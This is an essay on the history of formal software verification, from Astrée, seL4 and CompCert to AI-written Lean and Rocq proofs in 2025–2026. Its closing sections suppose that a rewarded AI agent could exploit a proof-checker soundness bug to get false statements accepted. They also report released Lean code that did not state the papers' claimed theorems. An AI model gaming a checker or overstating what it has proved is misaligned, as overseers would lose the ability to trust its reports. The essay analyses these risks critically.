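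An analyser that always includes every possible value is called sound. It never misses a real error of the kind it checks for, but it may raise many false alarms. Even one alarm per hundred operations would mean 1,000 alarms in a program with 100,000 operations, and someone would have to investigate each one.

The Astrée team reduced the number by designing the tool for one family of programs. Airbus generated most of its flight-control code automatically from diagrams, and the programs ran in a fixed order, repeating the same cycle at regular intervals. A counter that goes up by 1 every cycle would eventually become too large to store if the program ran forever, but a flight has a maximum length. At 100 cycles a second, the counter reaches only 3.6 million in ten hours, far below the limit for a 32-bit integer. The team gave Astrée facts like the maximum flight length, along with special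 methods for analyzing the digital filters that smooth sensor signals.

*The Astrée Static Analyzer* (École Normale Supérieure) reports that in November 2003 Astrée analysed the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340, a program of 132,000 lines, in 80 minutes on an ordinary PC. It proved that the program had no run-time errors and raised no false alarms. Airbus began using Astrée on A380 software in late 2004, a few months before that aircraft's first flight. Cousot (2007) put the A380's main flight-control program at a million lines.

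The École Normale Supérieure describes Astrée as fully automatic, but an Airbus trial shows that users sometimes had to help. In *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, Souyris and Delmas analysed a program of about 200,000 lines, and each run took six hours. The first run produced 467 alarms. Changing some settings left 327. Many of these came from one widely used function, and after Souyris and Delmas set Astrée to analyse the possible values of one variable separately, only 11 remained. One of the 11 was genuine. The program stored a number in a way that the C standard leaves to each compiler, which was probably harmless because most compilers would have handled it correctly. Souyris and Delmas eventually removed every false alarm.

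Souyris and Delmas wrote that a proof of this kind is "obviously not a proof that this program is safe". A program could be free of run-time errors and still move a wing flap the wrong way. Airbus used other tools to check timing, memory use and rounding errors. Engineers used testing and engineering analysis to determine whether the aircraft responded properly to the pilot.

### Conditions for routine use

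People usually attribute these successes to stable and simple specifications, the high cost of failure, restricted programming styles, automated tools and a paying customer. Such factors are easy to find in hindsight, so the failed projects are a useful check on them.

The stability of a specification seems to have mattered more than its simplicity. The rule for floating-point division is short, but Kaivola and colleagues found specifying 2,700 microinstructions a formidable task, especially for internal operations with little documentation. They could justify the effort because new Intel chips have to run old programs, so much of the specification carries over from one chip to the next. The property Astrée checks can also be reused, because it applies to every C program. A payroll system has thousands of changing pay rates, so far less of its specification can be reused.

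The risk of a costly failure did not ensure that verification succeeded, since the designers of SIFT, the security kernels and VIPER were also trying to prevent disasters. It probably mattered more who would pay. Intel paid for the Pentium recall itself, whereas a computer maker could sell the military an ordinary operating system without paying for the secrets it might leak. A failure could also be expensive without seriously harming users. Shirriff mostly agrees with Intel that the Pentium bug was unimportant in practice, and could identify only one person, Nicely, who had noticed it in actual use.

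Restrictions on programming were essential for Astrée, which does not handle programs that request memory as they run or functions that call themselves. Its developers later built a version for programs whose tasks can interrupt one another, and Airbus supplied a program of this kind with 1.6 million lines. After four years the new tool could analyse all of it but still raised many alarms, according to *INS*, a project summary from the French national research agency (ANR). Intel is a partial exception, because its verifiers had little influence over how designers wrote their circuits, which were often so heavily optimised that they were "almost wrong". The verifiers succeeded partly because calculations pass through an execution unit in a fairly simple sequence. They had more trouble with control logic, where different operations affect one another.

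No project was fully automatic. The line 14 developers had to guide thousands of proofs, and Intel's verifiers wrote an invariant with about 800 parts. Kaivola and colleagues called finding such invariants "something of a black art". Automation was most valuable for repeating proofs. Intel reran a selection of its proofs every night and all of them every week, so designers usually learned quickly when they had introduced a bug. Intel's experience shows that proofs can survive frequent changes to a program when the specification stays mostly the same and a computer redoes the proof. De Millo and colleagues had doubted that proofs could survive such changes.

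All three fields had someone willing to pay for proof, but so did SIFT and the early security kernels. Intel and Airbus had the advantage of using the tools on their own products, so they did not have to persuade customers to pay extra for a proof. DEC did have to persuade customers, and it cancelled its VAX kernel because it expected too few buyers.

Kaivola and colleagues suggest another condition, that proof should replace some existing work. If a company tests a design thoroughly and then adds proof, the tests find most of the bugs first and the proof seems not worth the effort. Proving only part of a design helps little, because engineers still need nearly all the tests to cover the rest. Intel could drop most of its tests for the execution cluster only when proof covered nearly everything those tests did, and the Roissy developers could drop unit tests for similar reasons. The Orange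 Book's A1 class did not let companies drop any work, because it required a design proof in addition to everything the lower classes required.

Intel took about fourteen years to reach that point after its first demonstration in 1995, with each project reusing methods and code from earlier ones. Even then, the verifiers missed two bugs because they were still developing methods for control logic while working to the chip's deadline. Kaivola and colleagues concluded that proof can compete with testing on cost where verifiers can "concentrate on verification, instead of solving verification research problems".

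## seL4, CompCert and HACMS: full proofs of small systems

By the mid-1990s hardly any large program had a proof, yet many worked well. Telephone exchanges ran continuously on tens of millions of lines of code, which engineers updated thousands of times a year. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, Hoare (1996) recalled that twenty years earlier it had been reasonable to expect errors to severely limit the size of programs. He asked why they had not, and concluded that proof had played only a small direct part. Over the next twenty years researchers completed proofs of a few small systems, mostly where the less laborious methods he described work badly.

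### Hoare's answer

Hoare mostly credited methods that other engineers also use. Managers made designers defend their work to experienced colleagues at each stage. Good testing exposed weaknesses in how a team worked as well as faults in its program. Programmers also left large safety margins by checking for conditions that should never arise and writing separate programs to find and reset damaged data. Hoare reported that such programs had raised the average time between crashes of one system from hours to months.

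The success of debugging was harder to explain. Hoare compared it to swatting only the mosquitoes that bite, which does not work on real mosquitoes. He suggested that debugging works because some bugs cause errors almost at once, while a much larger number hardly ever do. Suppose users of a mature system report 100 new errors a year, and each error would turn up only once in 5,000 years. The system must then contain about 500,000 of them. Fixing every reported error would take 1,000 years to reduce the total by a fifth, so it may be better to leave them alone.

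The argument depends on people using programs in much the same way every day, so that they rarely encounter most of the errors. An attacker looks for those errors deliberately. An error that ordinary users would meet once in 5,000 years may be easy to trigger for someone who has read the code. By 2003 Hoare himself was citing viruses, which often entered through simple programming errors, as a reason for new work on proof.

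He also thought that research on proof had helped indirectly by shaping programming languages, for example by giving a theoretical basis to the checks compilers make on each variable's type. In his view, industry was about twenty years behind research, and this was healthy. He added that "no researcher should be blamed for failure of early predictions" made to win funding, provided the research had produced useful understanding. Even so, a funder who has to choose between programmes needs to know how far to trust such predictions.

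### The million-line challenge

In January 2003, in *The Verifying Compiler*, Hoare called on computer scientists to build a compiler that would prove programs correct before running them, a goal he listed as "abandoned in 1970s". He thought that faster machines, better proof tools and a large stock of open-source code had made it feasible. The project might take 1,000 person-years of research over ten years or more. If it succeeded, the compiler would be a standard part of a widely used set of programming tools, and researchers would have tried it on millions of lines of open-source code and removed thousands of errors. Hoare looked forward to a day when ordinary commercial software would have an 80 percent chance of needing no corrections in its first ten years.

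Researchers then proposed deadlines. Hoare (2005), in *The Verifying Compiler, a Grand Challenge for Computing Research*, wrote that researchers might meet the challenge fifty years after James King proposed it, or by about 2020. In July 2005 Hoare and Misra, in *Verified software*, proposed building a repository of hundreds of realistic programs, totalling more than a million lines of mechanically checked code, within twenty years. Two years later Hoare, Misra and colleagues (2007), in their manifesto *The Verified Software Initiative*, allowed fifteen years to produce a theory of programming, a set of tools and a collection of verified programs that could replace unverified ones in use. Shankar, in slides also titled *The Verified Software Initiative*, gave this project the million-line target too. Hoare, Misra and colleagues listed unsteady funding and a shortage of trained people among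 the risks, and conceded that the project "may well fail".

All three deadlines have passed, and the project missed its main target. Shankar's *The Verified Software Programme* (September 2022) described a six-week research programme that was still laying the foundation for a science of verified software. IFIP's international working group, *WG 1.9/2.15 Verified Software*, met in April 2026 and still lists collecting programs for the Initiative's repository among its aims. No mainstream compiler proves ordinary programs correct, and commercial software still needs constant corrections.

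The project deserves partial credit. Hoare and Misra recognised several levels of verification, and the lowest required only the absence of particular errors, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. Airbus was using Astrée to check programs of up to about a million lines for such errors, though Airbus's code is private and all of one type. The compiler for Rust, which had its first stable release in 2015, also rejects most memory errors automatically. But programmers have to rewrite old code in Rust to benefit, and Hoare had treated a new language as a separate challenge.

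Project Everest (2025), which Microsoft Research began in 2016, came closest to producing the manifesto's replacement programs. It aimed to build verified substitutes for the software that secures web connections, and Mozilla put some of its cryptographic code into the Firefox browser. Researchers could evidently produce verified code that people wanted to use, but they had badly misjudged how much they could produce by the deadline and how general the tools would be.

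### seL4's chain of proofs

The most complete proof of a general-purpose system covers seL4, an operating-system kernel from the Australian research centre NICTA and the University of New South Wales. It is a microkernel, so it does only the most basic jobs, such as sharing out memory and passing messages between programs. Device drivers run outside it like ordinary programs. A program can use an object only if it holds a capability, an unforgeable token that grants a particular right over that object.

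Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) described a proof in Isabelle that links seL4's C code to a specification through an intermediate layer. The team later added a link to machine code.

| Layer | What it describes | Lines | Proof linking it to the layer above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | What each kernel operation does | 4,900 | None needed |
| Executable specification | How the kernel does it, including its data structures | 13,000 | 110,000 lines, 8 person-years |
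| C program | The source code of the kernel | 8,700 | 55,000 lines, 3 person-years |
| Machine code | The instructions the processor runs | Compiled from the C | Largely automatic, 2 person-years |

The scheduler, which decides what runs next, shows how the layers differ. The abstract specification lets it choose any thread (a running piece of a program) that is ready, or leave the processor idle. The executable specification requires it to search a set of queues from the highest priority to the lowest and take the first thread that is ready. The C program does the same with linked lists in memory.

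The seL4 team linked the layers by refinement, as the developers of Paris metro line 14 had done, so every step of a lower layer had to match one that the layer above allowed. For example, where one layer allows the scheduler to pick any ready thread, a lower layer can require it to pick the first ready thread in the queues. Many properties proved about the short abstract specification therefore also hold for the C program.

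Establishing invariants took 80 percent of the effort on the first link. The team proved more than 150 of them, and every operation in the kernel has to preserve them all. Some allow the kernel to reuse memory safely. Before reusing a block of memory, the kernel must check that nothing still refers to the old contents, but searching the whole memory every time would be slow. The kernel therefore keeps its capabilities in a tree. One invariant is that every object in use has a capability somewhere. Another is that if the object lies in a given block, its capability must be a descendant of the block's own. So if the block's capability has no descendants, nothing in the block is in use, and the kernel can check this quickly and locally.

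As long as the assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop, even if a program deliberately sends it malformed requests. The proof also exposed 144 defects in the C code, in addition to the 16 that student projects and work on a version for another processor had exposed before verification began in earnest. Most of the 144 were typing mistakes, misreadings of the specification or places that someone had forgotten to update. In one, the hardware used the value 255 to signal that no interrupt was waiting, but the code checked for 0. Many of these simple mistakes could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

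In 2009 the team assumed the correctness of the compiler, the hardware, 600 lines of assembly code, the management of the processor's caches (small, fast stores of recently used data) and 1,200 lines of start-up code. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, excluded the start-up code and counted 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C as verified.

Sewell, Myreen and Klein (2013), in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, removed the need to assume that the compiler was correct. They proved that the machine code it had produced for seL4 matched the C, without verifying the compiler itself. This worked with an unmodified version of gcc, a standard compiler, at a modest level of optimisation.

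Klein and colleagues conceded that a cynic could say the proof showed only that the code had the same bugs as the specification. They replied that the specification was easier to reason about than the C program and, in the same notation, a third as long. This modestly supports McCarthy's hope that specifications would be much shorter than programs.

Later proofs, reported by Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, gave a better answer. They showed that the specification enforces access control and that a correctly configured kernel stops information from passing between programs that should be isolated. These properties are redundant specifications of the kind McCarthy had recommended. The proofs do not cover leaks through the processor's caches, which attacks like Spectre exploit.

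### What CompCert preserves

A proof about C code is of little use if the compiler translates the code wrongly. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues at Inria, the French computing research institute, built CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof in Coq (now Rocq). The theorem, which Leroy explained in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009), covers programs that CompCert translates successfully and that never do anything the C language leaves undefined, such as dividing by zero. For these, the translated program's observable behaviour is always one that the original allowed. Observable behaviour includes inputs, outputs and whether the program finishes, but not how long it takes.

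The theorem guarantees that compiled code behaves as its source program does, including any mistakes. If someone compiled the faulty binary search from Bentley's textbook, the machine code would compute the same wrong midpoint. Once the program tried to read outside the list, its behaviour would be undefined and the theorem would no longer apply.

Leroy acknowledged that a compiler rejecting every program would also satisfy the theorem. Gerhart and Yelowitz's "absurd program test" is meant to catch such cases. This one does little harm, because users notice immediately when a compiler rejects their program, whereas a wrong translation can stay hidden for years.

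CompCert translated a program in 14 passes, and Leroy proved that each preserved behaviour. For some difficult steps, he verified only a checker for the result. Deciding which variables to keep in the processor's registers, for example, has many acceptable solutions, so an unverified routine proposes one and a verified checker accepts or rejects it. A mistake in the routine can stop the compilation but cannot produce a wrong program. The whole development took three person-years and about 42,000 lines of Coq, of which only 14 percent were the compiler itself. The compiled programs ran about 12 percent slower than those gcc produced at a normal level of optimisation, a small enough loss for many safety-critical uses.

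### Bugs in verified systems

Two groups later searched for bugs in software that came with proofs. Their results are better evidence than a developer's own report because both groups were trying to find failures.

Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr, in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), fuzzed compilers with their tool Csmith, which generated random C programs that avoided undefined behaviour. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one compiler's output differed from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested both crashed and silently produced wrong code on valid programs.

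CompCert also had faults at first, but they lay outside its verified parts. Some were in the front end, which reads the C program and simplifies it before the verified passes begin. Another came from the formal model of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the numbers an instruction can contain. CompCert produced an instruction containing −44,432, but the instruction had only 16 bits for the number, which can hold nothing below −32,768. The assembler, which turns CompCert's output into machine code, rejected the instruction.

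Yang and colleagues also found many bugs in the other compilers' optimising passes, but none in CompCert's. After CompCert's developers had fixed the early faults, about six years of processor time spent on testing revealed no more wrong code. CompCert attempts fewer optimisations than gcc, but this alone seems unlikely to explain such a large difference. This result is probably the best evidence so far that a proof can remove a whole class of bugs from a program of realistic size. Leroy's team later extended the proof to more of the front end.

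In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang, Wang and Krishnamurthy studied a harder kind of program, the distributed system, in which several computers cooperate over a network that may lose, delay or repeat messages. They examined three research systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They read the source code and documentation, focusing on what the proofs assumed, and ran tests where those assumptions looked doubtful.

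They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim, a thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. Chapar's proof, for instance, did not allow for repeated messages, but the real network could deliver a message twice and leave copies of the data inconsistent. In Verdi, a crash at the wrong moment while a server was saving its state could lose data. Three were in specifications, one of which did not guarantee that each request would take effect exactly once. The last two were in the verification tools and could undermine the claim that a program had passed verification.

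None of the 16 bugs was in the verified protocols, the rules the computers follow to reach agreement. Bug reports for comparable unverified systems included a dozen protocol errors, so the proofs seem to have worked where they applied. But users need the whole system to work, and a server with a correct protocol can still lose their data. These were research prototypes, and wide use would probably have exposed some of the bugs. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool to test the boundary between verified and unverified code, and it could detect 13 of the 16.

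### HACMS and the attacks on two aircraft

From 2012 to 2017 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), which Britain's research agency ARIA later took as a model. It aimed to find out whether formal methods could protect vehicles from hackers. DARPA hired a red team, a group of professional attackers, to test the results.

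One vehicle was a small commercial quadcopter. The red team easily took control of the original version. The software company Galois then rewrote the flight software in Ivory, a language it had designed to rule out memory errors, and the red team could not break into the new version. Later versions also had a second computer, which ran seL4 and isolated the drone's camera software from its essential functions.

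Boeing applied the same approach to the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. In a 2015 test, which Kevin Hartnett described in *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (2016), the red team had six weeks and started with access to part of the helicopter's computer system, but could not reach the critical parts from there. In February 2017 the helicopter flew with a safety pilot aboard while rogue camera software and a virus from a maintenance worker's USB stick attacked its mission computer. Klein and colleagues reported in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018) that the attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect flight safety.

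Only a small part of the software had a full proof. On the mission computers, seL4 separated the components, and engineers used tools with formal foundations to specify which ones could communicate. Ivory prevented memory errors in the drone's flight software but did not ensure that its calculations were right. The camera software ran on Linux, which had no proof. The engineers assumed that attackers would take over Linux and limited what they could do from there. Nobody proved that either aircraft would fly safely, and proofs about software cannot prevent radio jamming.

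Schell's old objection to such tests was that the attackers might only have lacked skill. It is weaker here because the red team began inside the system, with more access than most real attackers would have, and the seL4 proof is an independent reason to think that one route out was closed. The engineers' method also took less work than proving everything, since they could keep most of the existing software and put the proof where it blocked an attack.

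### Costs and maintenance

Klein and colleagues calculated in 2014 that seL4 and its correctness proof had taken 22.7 person-years, nine of them spent on general tools, or $362 per line of C. They estimated that a team could build and verify a similar kernel in eight person-years, at $127 per line, about twice the effort of development without a proof. The security proofs added $78 per line.

They compared this with an industry rule of thumb for the cost of software at the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, the international successor to the Orange Book. They gave that figure as $10,000 per line in 2009, then corrected it to $1,000 in 2014, calling the earlier number "an embarrassing typo". The correction reduced seL4's apparent cost advantage from about 28-fold to less than threefold, and the evidence for even the smaller advantage is weak because it relies on a rule of thumb.

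In the early 1980s, specialists verified two to six lines of code a day. The seL4 team spent 11 person-years on its proof, not counting the tools, which at 220 working days a year is three to four lines a day. The team proved a much stronger result about a larger and faster program, so its tools had clearly improved, but the labour per line had hardly changed in 25 years. At seL4's actual rate, a million lines would take about 2,600 person-years, and even at the hoped-for rate, more than 900. Hoare and Misra had allowed a little over half of their 1,000 or so person-years for this work. In 2014 Klein and colleagues expected automation to halve the cost "in the near future", but the large reductions came only with AI-written proofs from 2025.

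CompCert took less effort, at roughly half a person-year per thousand lines of compiler. But a line of Coq usually does more than a line of C, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

The effort required to change seL4 and repair its proof varied widely. The team added one simple operation in a day and repaired the proof in less than a week. Adding a new kind of capability changed less than 5 percent of the code but broke many invariants, and repairing the proof took about a person-year, or 17 percent of the original effort. The team maintained the proofs through years of such changes, as Intel had with its own. By 2014, the proofs and specifications together had grown to 480,000 lines.

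The proofs protect users from programming errors in the verified code, including the rare ones that attackers search for, but not from errors in the assumptions. The release notes for seL4 16.0.0 describe a bug that could crash the kernel when a program requested cache maintenance for memory that was no longer in use. The bug affected verified versions for 32-bit Arm processors because the proof assumed that cache operations were correct. The team had listed that assumption in 2009, so the theorem was still true.

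Not everyone who uses seL4 has a verified kernel. Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, warned users not to assume that they do. A 2024 presentation of the project's plans listed 18 of seL4's 32 configurations as verified. Heiser (2026), who leads the research, wrote that the proofs still applied only to a single processor core, though work on a multicore version was under way. According to seL4's *Verified Configurations*, the proofs also exclude start-up and the hardware that controls which memory a device can access.

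Both systems are nevertheless used in practice. Heiser reports that seL4 runs in security-critical and safety-critical systems. AbsInt, the German company that sells Astrée, also sells CompCert, and the engine maker MTU has used it for software that controls emergency generators in nuclear power plants. People are still extending the proofs. For example, seL4's developers have completed a proof of confidentiality for 64-bit Arm processors.

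Some of the older results have lapsed. In 2011 researchers calculated the longest time seL4 could take to respond, which matters for systems that must react within a deadline. The analysis became unusable after Arm stopped publishing how long its processors take to carry out each instruction. *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, 2026) describes rebuilding it for the RISC-V processor design. By then the kernel had grown to just over 11,000 lines. Sillitoe, a recent graduate with no experience of formal methods, needed five to six months of full-time work to get the analysis tool to handle all of it.

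## Proofs written by AI, 2025 to 2026

For most of its history, formal verification was expensive mainly because it needed so much expert labour. Even the seL4 team verified only three or four lines of code per working day. In 2025 general-purpose AI systems began to write proofs that a proof assistant would accept, and by late 2026 they were writing millions of lines in a few weeks. People still have to decide what to prove and check that the formal statement means what they intended. Most of the errors found since then are in those statements or in software that the proofs assume is correct.

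### Two early trials

Galois, the company that rewrote the flight software for the HACMS drone, tried Claude Code in 2025. Claude Code is Anthropic's AI programming agent, which can edit files and run tools. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes how one researcher used the agent to formalise in Lean a 2009 paper on reasoning about programs with several threads. The researcher, who had co-written the 2009 paper, managed the project and wrote almost none of the Lean code. The agent would attempt a proof, run Lean, read the error messages and try again.

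This completed about half of the project's plan in 2,535 lines of Lean, but the researcher thought it had probably taken longer than working by hand. Lean caught most of the agent's mistakes. Occasionally, the agent misunderstood a concept in a way that caused no error, wrote the misunderstanding into its comments and later relied on those comments. Only an expert could fix this. Lean also could not check whether the definitions, which made up more than 60 percent of the code, matched the paper.

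Theorem, a formal-methods company, chose a task that largely avoided this problem. In its *lf-lean* project, AI models translated all 1,276 statements in the textbook *Logical Foundations* from Rocq to Lean. The original serves as the specification for a translation, so Theorem wrote a program that takes any Rocq statement and generates the theorem a correct translation must satisfy. Another tool converted each Lean translation back into Rocq, where the models had to prove that the two versions matched.

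Theorem counted two statements as matched only if each implied the other and their parts corresponded. With the first condition alone, all true statements would be equivalent, and "1 = 1" would be a valid translation of "this compiler is correct".

The models never managed to translate a statement together with more than nine others it depended on. Theorem instead gave them dependencies that they had already translated and verified, so each new proof had to cover only the new statement. Maurer had defended this modular approach in 1979.

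The models translated and verified 97 percent of the statements without help. The rest depended on six hard statements, which people solved in about 15 hours. The models then completed the others. Theorem estimated that the whole task would have taken people about 2.75 years, or 350 times as long as they spent. That estimate is a guess, since people never did the whole task themselves, and the 15 hours exclude the time spent building the translation system. A textbook is also an easier subject than ordinary software, which seldom comes with a complete specification.

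### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Many open-source libraries have no formal specification but do have fuzz tests, which Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs on a large scale. Each test has an entry point, a small program that passes arbitrary data to the library, and implies that the program should not crash, whatever the data. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), published with Theorem on 22 October, describes how Claude proved security properties of this kind for 123 libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the conditions attached to the proofs.

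The researchers started with the entry point and its library, compiled into a single program for RISC-V processors. A formal model described how the processor carries out instructions and how Linux responds to the program's requests. The theorem was that, for every input under 64 MB, the modelled program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. Claude wrote a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checked it against the theorem. When Claude found a bug, it also patched the code.

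A simplified example shows how an attempted proof can reveal a bug. Suppose a program reads text one byte at a time until it finds a closing quotation mark. Proving that it never reads past the end of the input requires the invariant i < n, where i is the current position and n is the length of the input. If the input has five bytes, at positions 0 to 4, and no closing mark, the program moves from position 4 to position 5, and the invariant fails. The proof cannot be completed until someone adds a check that i < n.

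A fuzzer finds such a bug only if it produces an input that triggers it. That is easy in this example, but other bugs need a rare combination of values, and a 20-byte input has 2^160 possible values. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed. One error, in the XML-reading library libexpat, let certain inputs overflow a block of memory. Some of the bugs had gone undetected for years, which is good evidence that the proofs added something to the testing.

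According to EconoTimes, Anthropic said the work took a few weeks. The post has fifteen authors. If all of them had worked full time for six weeks, the total would be about two person-years, compared with 11 for the original seL4 proof. The comparison is rough because the theorems are very different and the team could build on earlier tools. Anthropic also published specifications for entry points that Claude had failed to prove, so 239 is not a success rate.

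The project comes closer than any earlier one to the million lines of checked code that Hoare and Misra wanted by 2025, at least at the lowest of their levels of verification. Researchers reached roughly that scale about a year late, using a general-purpose AI system instead of the verifying compiler Hoare had proposed.

### What the no-crash theorems leave out

The theorems describe programs that few people will run. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic acknowledging that most people use these libraries on x86 or Arm processors. People also usually link them at run time to glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. Anthropic and Theorem instead used musl, a simpler C library, and built it into each program in advance.

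Because the proof is about machine code, nobody has to trust the compiler, but the theorem applies to only one compiled program. A new release of the library, or a version for another processor, needs a new proof. The bug fixes are more portable, because a correction to the source code helps everyone who compiles it.

The model also allows only one thread and a fixed amount of memory, so it excludes hardware faults and errors caused by threads interfering with each other. The theorem covers only the parts of a library that the entry point can reach.

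Even within these limits, a program can be wrong without crashing. A library that read every number in a file as 0 would satisfy the theorem, and so would one patched to reject every input. This matters little for code that people wrote before anyone thought of proving it, but someone needs to check that Claude's patches preserve the library's intended behavior.

Zellic, a security company, and its partner V12 have begun work on the more common setting, x86 Linux with glibc. They started in mid-September 2026 and within about six weeks had published a Lean proof about a complete program for that setting. Such programs are much harder to verify than those that use musl on RISC-V. Before a simple C program reaches its own first instruction, glibc on x86 typically runs about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl on RISC-V. The function that compares two pieces of text has 14 instructions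 in musl on RISC-V, while the version that glibc selected for Zellic's processor has 316, including 45 jumps.

Zellic's theorem assumes the exact processor of the company's test system. Under that assumption, every run that reaches the main part of the program ends in a specified way. A run may instead crash during glibc's start-up, although the theorem limits what the program can do before the crash. Leip states these exceptions openly, but a customer who heard only that Zellic had verified the program "end to end" would probably not guess them.

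### The length of the proofs

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) and OpenNET both put the total for the fuzz-test proofs at about 180 million lines. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) gives a billion lines for the same project without explaining the difference. Even the lower figure is more than 1,000 times the length of the original seL4 proofs.

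The difference looks much smaller relative to the amount of code. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. The original seL4 proofs had 165,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C, or about 19 lines per line of C.

These ratios measure different things. The seL4 proof covered the kernel's C code and assumed the compiler and start-up code were correct. Claude's proofs go one machine instruction at a time and cover the whole process, including start-up and the parts of the C library that the program uses. A line of C usually compiles to several instructions, so counting by lines of C would give Claude's proofs a higher ratio.

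The two teams also proved different things. The seL4 proof established that the kernel did everything its specification required, which is much more than not crashing. People who write proofs by hand also have a much stronger reason to keep them short than an AI agent does. When Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 2026, it wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Anthropic found that about 7 percent of the lines, excluding boilerplate, came from failed early attempts.

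Nobody will read 13 million lines of proof, and checking them with a proof assistant takes a powerful computer. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who had been leading a human effort to formalise the same theorem, tried to check Claude's proof on his own computer, but it ran out of memory. He succeeded after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Outsiders may therefore need help from the company that produced such a proof to check it.

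### Proofs of stronger properties

Researchers have also used AI to prove that programs follow a specification, not just that they don't crash. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a widely used compression format, follows the format's published standard. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it matched a formal description of how Python behaves.

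The specification might have been wrong, because Python is usually defined as whatever its main implementation, CPython, does. The researchers therefore ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95 percent of cases and differed in about 850, which were known edge cases according to OpenNET. These tests checked the specification against CPython, which the proof could not do.

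The most ambitious example concerns Signal, the encrypted messaging service. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system in which one AI agent writes specifications with human guidance and others search for proofs. Lean's kernel then checks each proof against the specification that people approved. The agents proved several security properties of Signal's code as compiled for Arm processors. These include forward secrecy, meaning that someone who steals a user's current keys still cannot read earlier messages, and post-compromise security, meaning that a conversation can become secure again after such a theft.

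Earlier proofs about such protocols mostly covered abstract descriptions of the messages, so a programming error could still have exposed users. Chaudhuri and colleagues call theirs the first to connect such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. It covers only part of that implementation. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the compiled program handled only one-to-one sessions and messages.

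Chaudhuri and colleagues count about 6.5 million lines of proof, while *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, DeepMind's announcement by Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), gives "over three million". The proof rests on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model, and that number matters more for trust. An error in those lines could make the theorem misleading, and Lean would not detect it. They are only 1/250 as long as the 6.5-million-line proof, but about three times as long as the whole C program of seL4. A team of experts could read them all, though it would be serious work.

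### Faults beneath the proof

The compression program lean-zip shows what can go wrong in the software that a correct proof relies on. Ten AI agents wrote it in Lean and proved, among other things, that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes how a programmer then attacked it using another AI agent. The programmer first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not see that the code came with proofs and give up.

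Over about 19 hours, the agent's fuzzers ran the program more than 105 million times and found no memory errors in the verified code. They found that a malformed archive could crash lean-zip's unverified code for reading ZIP files. They also found a serious bug in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses.

The runtime bug, like the one in Bentley's binary search, was an integer overflow. To store n bytes, the runtime requested n + 24 bytes of memory, using the extra 24 for information about the block. It stored this sum as a 64-bit number, which cannot exceed 2^64 − 1. If a file gave the size of its contents as 2^64 − 1 bytes, the sum wrapped around to 23. The runtime then set aside 23 bytes but let the program read far more than that into them. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger the bug, which affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

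The lean-zip proofs held and the bugs were in the code around them, as with CompCert and the verified distributed systems. This case is more worrying in one respect, because a fault in a shared runtime affects every program that depends on it, although one repair also helps all of them.

The theorem about lean-zip is also narrower than it sounds. Taken alone, it would hold for a program that "compressed" data by copying it unchanged. And it covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, whereas an attacker would send a file made some other way. The program's resistance to such files came largely from the Lean language, which rules out most memory errors.

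The proof checker may have faults too. In August 2026 Leonardo de Moura, the chief architect of Lean, published an analysis of a soundness bug in its kernel, a bug that could allow the kernel to accept a proof of a false statement. Such bugs used to seem a remote danger, because a person trying to prove something true was unlikely to stumble on one. An AI agent that gets credit whenever the kernel accepts a proof might find one through persistence.

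A kernel bug does not make earlier theorems false, and it is fairly easy to deal with. Once the developers have fixed the kernel, anyone can recheck a stored proof with it or with an independently written checker. No comparable procedure exists for a badly chosen statement.

### Whether the theorem is the intended one

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. In the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard found that of 290 results with Lean code, around 38, or about 13 percent, had code that did not even state the paper's main theorem. In one paper, for example, OpenAI claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that has been open since 1960, but the main theorem in the Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4.

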